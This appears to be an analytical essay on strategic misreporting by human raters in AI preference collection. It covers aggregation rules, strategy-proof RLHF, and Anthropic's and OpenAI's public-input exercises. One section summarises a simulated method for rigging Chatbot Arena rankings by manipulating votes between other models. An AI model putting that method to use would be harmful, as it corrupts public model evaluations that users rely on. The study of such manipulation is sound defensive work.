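Many raters are paid to do a job. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid American raters at least $15.50 an hour to compare two models. A rater who has agreed to pick the more accurate answer but instead picks the one that suits her politics is like the juror who promised to name the best entry and named another. The developer can discard her judgements without overriding anyone's will, because it hired her to measure something and she reported a false measurement.

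*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats raters in this way. It assumes that a hidden "true preference" lies behind each comparison, and estimates how reliably each rater identifies it. The approach is structured like Rawls's criminal trial, in which the truth exists before the verdict. It suits questions of fact, such as whether a program runs. On questions of value, a method that infers reliability from agreement may treat a sincere minority as unreliable. The paper says the hidden preference isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the effect may be much the same for a rater who loses influence for disagreeing.

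Users who click to approve an answer may be judging it, thanking the model or clicking at random. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes that developers show each user answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and use her choices to decide how much weight to give her feedback. This should catch careless clicking, but it would be less effective against an organised group whose members chose the better model's answer on most prompts and misreported only on the few topics they cared about.

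People are most like voters when a developer asks them how its models should behave, especially if it tells them that their answers will become rules. But asking people to state their values is also like running a survey, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* makes this comparison for collecting preference data. If a developer asks for a person's sincere view, a strategic answer is false, even if it would be a sensible vote.

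A developer that wants to measure opinion therefore needs f(p), the result that sincere answers would give. If it has promised to do whatever the participants choose, they can reasonably expect f(v), the result of the answers they gave. Developers should say which result they want, since otherwise a participant can't tell whether she is reporting her opinion or casting a ballot.

### Exaggeration under averages and medians

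Suppose five raters choose how cautious a model should be, on a numerical scale with no upper limit. Their ideal settings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and each rater prefers settings closer to their own ideal.

| Rule | Result if everyone is sincere | Result if the last rater reports 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.6 | 9 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |

Under the average, the last rater gets what she wants by reporting 31. Under the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating, because she is already above the middle. She could change the result only by reporting a number below 4, which would move it further from her ideal. The two raters who want less than 4 could only raise the result, and the middle rater already has her ideal setting, so nobody has a reason to misreport.

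Limiting the scale to numbers from 0 to 10 reduces the problem. If the last rater reports 10 and the others are sincere, the average rises only to 4.8. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the three lowest raters report 0, the other two report 10, and the average is 4, the same as the median of their sincere ratings. Nobody can then do better by changing only her own report. Like burying, exaggeration helps one side most when the other side doesn't respond.

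The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far away the outlying raters are. It would be 4 whether the last rater's ideal was 5 or 90. It also doesn't reflect how badly a few people would suffer under a low setting.

It also works only if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the rater in the middle instead thinks a half-answer is worse than either a refusal or a full answer. She likes 10 best and dislikes a setting more the closer it is to 5. If she reports 10, the median is 5, her least favorite setting, so she does better by reporting 0, which makes the median 3.

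Real models also have many settings. A developer could take a separate median for each, such as length, caution or tone, but raters may care about combinations. A rater might want long answers from a frank model and short ones from a cautious model. Her best report on length then depends on the level of caution the group will choose.

### Training methods that discourage misreporting

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to train a model on feedback from strategic raters. Each rater judges pairs of answers. She values an answer at the weighted sum of several known features, such as detail or warmth, using her own weights. A strategic rater judges the pairs as though she had different weights.

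A training method, like a voting rule, is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater gains if she can expect to be more satisfied with the trained model. The definition uses expected satisfaction because even a sincere rater's judgements are partly random.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods fail this test. In one example with two raters, the first cares only about one feature, say detail, and the second only about another, say warmth. Answer 1 has 0.5 of each, while Answer 2 has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The method trains the model to give the answer with the higher total value.

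| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are sincere | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first rater reports if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her misreport | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater gets Answer 2 by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. This is close to burying, since she lowers the score of a rival answer she doesn't dislike. A similar trick works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to do as well as possible for the least satisfied rater. The first rater can pretend that Answer 1 would leave her with nothing, and the method then protects her from a loss she wouldn't have suffered.

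A single strategic rater can also do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. In the example that proves this, she claims to care intensely about a feature nobody values, and the method picks an answer nearly worthless to everyone, including her. But her report in that example carries as much weight as all the other raters' reports combined, and one rater among thousands would rarely have that much influence.

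Preventing all misreporting can also greatly reduce the total value raters get. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best possible total value, which is one per cent for a hundred raters. This can happen if the method always follows one rater, and her favourite answer is worthless to everyone else but only slightly better for her than the answer everyone else likes best. This is again a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

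Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategy-proof, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a rater's judgements.) It works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, with a range of other weights that could plausibly have produced her judgements.
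2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Repeat this for every plausible combination of weights.
3. For each way the model could behave, find the lowest value that any of these medians would give it.
4. Train the model to behave in the way whose lowest value is highest.

If k raters each make n comparisons and there are d features, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The limit also depends on how well the examples the rater judged cover the ways the model might behave. The model's shortfall from the best possible average value is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants and the quality of the examples. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second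 term from growing. That would be hard for a company that collects a few clicks from each of a million users.

Under this method, a rater may still exaggerate how much she likes a feature, though she has no reason to pretend to dislike it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know which features matter, and each rater's value for an answer must be a weighted sum of them. The model must also be able to combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. The best model then has as much as possible of each feature whose median weight is positive and as little as possible of the rest, so a rater can treat each feature as a separate question. But some features compete, since an answer can't be both extremely brief and extremely thorough. A rater may then again gain by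 misreporting how much they value one feature to get more of another.

The guarantee about average value also requires the median weight to be close to the average weight. Suppose three raters mildly dislike a feature, with weights of −1, and two badly need it, with weights of 4. The median is −1 but the average is 1, so the method removes a feature that would raise the total value. Adding raters doesn't help if opinion remains lopsided in this way.

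These results are proofs about idealised raters, so they don't show how often real raters misreport. A developer can also try to influence raters' incentives. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe earlier proposals to pay raters for honesty, and one by Hao and Duan to give more weight over time to raters who prove accurate. Payments may work for people a developer has hired, but are less practical for members of the public. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that a developer has to choose the incentives, the sampling and the rule for combining judgements as a set, with manipulation in mind.

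### Public rankings of models

Misreported preferences can also distort rankings of finished models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attempts to raise one model's rank. Voting for that model whenever it appeared was less effective than also manipulating votes between other models. Those votes can affect the model's rank because the site calculates all the ratings together.

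This simulation shows that rigging could work, not that anyone has done it. C's supporters in the hundred-voter election used information that the procedure left open to them, but a rigger who works out which model wrote each answer would be using information that the site hides so that people will judge only the answers. Even if no written rule forbids identifying the models, most visitors probably assume that the others are voting blind.

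### What the public decided at Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The two organisations wanted to write a constitution, meaning a list of principles for training a model. During training, another model uses a principle from the list to choose between two answers, so the participants voted on principles instead of rating answers.

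Huang and colleagues report that the 1,002 participants were broadly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company that recruited it didn't track race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after participants in a pilot submitted confused statements. They thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But Anthropic's blog post on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. This excluded people with little interest in the technology, who may still have to live with it.

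Participants voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and participants added 1,127 more. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant, badly worded or technically infeasible, which left 275.

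The researchers sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. Starting with the highest-scoring statements, they added to the constitution until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723.

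*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly right, because the score can favour a less popular statement with support on both sides. With groups making up 65 and 35 per cent of participants:

| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Overall agreement | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |
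| 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 | Yes |

This protects the smaller group from being outvoted but also gives organised voters within that group more power. Suppose every participant votes on a statement and 88 per cent of each group would sincerely agree with it, giving it a score of 0.77. If 35 of the roughly 350 people in the smaller group insincerely voted against it, its score would fall to 0.69, below the cutoff. Thirty-five insincere votes in the larger group would lower the score to just under 0.73, which would still be above the cutoff.

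Participants could also have gained from voting strategically without organising. Only the top 95 ideas were included, so someone could help her favourite statement by disagreeing with others she mildly liked. This is harder to defend as honest than a tactical vote under plurality rule, because clicking "Disagree" on a statement she agrees with misreports her opinion.

No campaign could have sent its supporters to take part, because a survey company chose the participants. The organisers also combined similar statements, so nobody could give an idea extra weight by submitting it many times. In its post, Anthropic says it removed invalid participants but doesn't mention checking for coordinated voting, which was probably a small risk among recruited strangers. If Anthropic had let anyone join, it would have needed the kind of identity checks that public agencies have struggled with.

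The developer still made choices that affected what the votes achieved. The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction and trained the model on prompts that Anthropic had used for its own constitution. Anthropic later said that reusing those prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to them. A principle like that could win nearly everyone's support and hardly affect the model. The first trained versions apologised for being harmful when someone typed "hey", so Anthropic gave less weight to the data on harmlessness. That change was sensible, but it affected the model's character, and no participant had voted on it.

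The resulting model was an experiment, and Claude continued at the time to rely on a constitution that Anthropic's employees had compiled. Huang and colleagues found that the experimental model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions they tested, and about as capable. These results are good reasons to take public input seriously, but they don't show that the public chose the model's rules, just as the quality of a vote's winner doesn't show that the group chose it.

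### What the public decided at OpenAI

The Model Spec, a document by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings.

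OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers that participants ranked. It then told a model to rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and an automated system drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some changes, deferred some and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

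| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What participants judged | Statements about how an AI should behave | Answers to particular prompts |
| Who supplied the options | Mostly the participants | OpenAI |
| How proposals qualified | A score calculated from the votes | Internal review |
| What the exercise affected | Experimental models | The Model Spec |
| Who made the final decision | Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI |

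OpenAI describes no safeguards against organised groups, though again it recruited the participants itself. No formula connected participants' rankings to the Model Spec, so a strategic participant couldn't have told whether exaggerating would help. But without a formula, the rankings were only advice, like comments in a consultation.

### Who controlled the agenda

By the test for agenda control, participants in Anthropic's exercise had more power over the options than those in OpenAI's. Anthropic's participants could write new statements and put them to a vote, unless the moderators removed them. OpenAI's participants could explain their views and write their own criteria for judging answers, but they couldn't add a prompt or an answer to the ranking. If all four answers were refusals, nobody could vote for one that helped.

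Neither group had power over the final decision, and a company has reasons to keep that power. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants judging a single conversation might not see, such as whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate people on a large scale. It would be reckless to adopt a dangerous rule because a thousand people had liked it. But a company that can reject any proposal has only consulted the public, and shouldn't claim that the public decided. People who can only advise a company do not control what it does, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that public feedback can "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

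When Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. Although the survey wasn't a vote on who should write a model's rules, and Anthropic wrote the questions, the result is another reason to let an outside body choose the prompts, or at least review proposals that a company rejects.

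A developer that wants to claim its participants had more say could publish the rule for combining their votes beforehand, list the proposals it will not accept, and commit to adopting the rest. Publishing the rule would make strategic voting easier, but it would give everyone the same chance to do it. Developers could also ask participants to approve the final wording. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with the people whose rankings had prompted them, so a change made in response to a participant's answers might not have been one she wanted.
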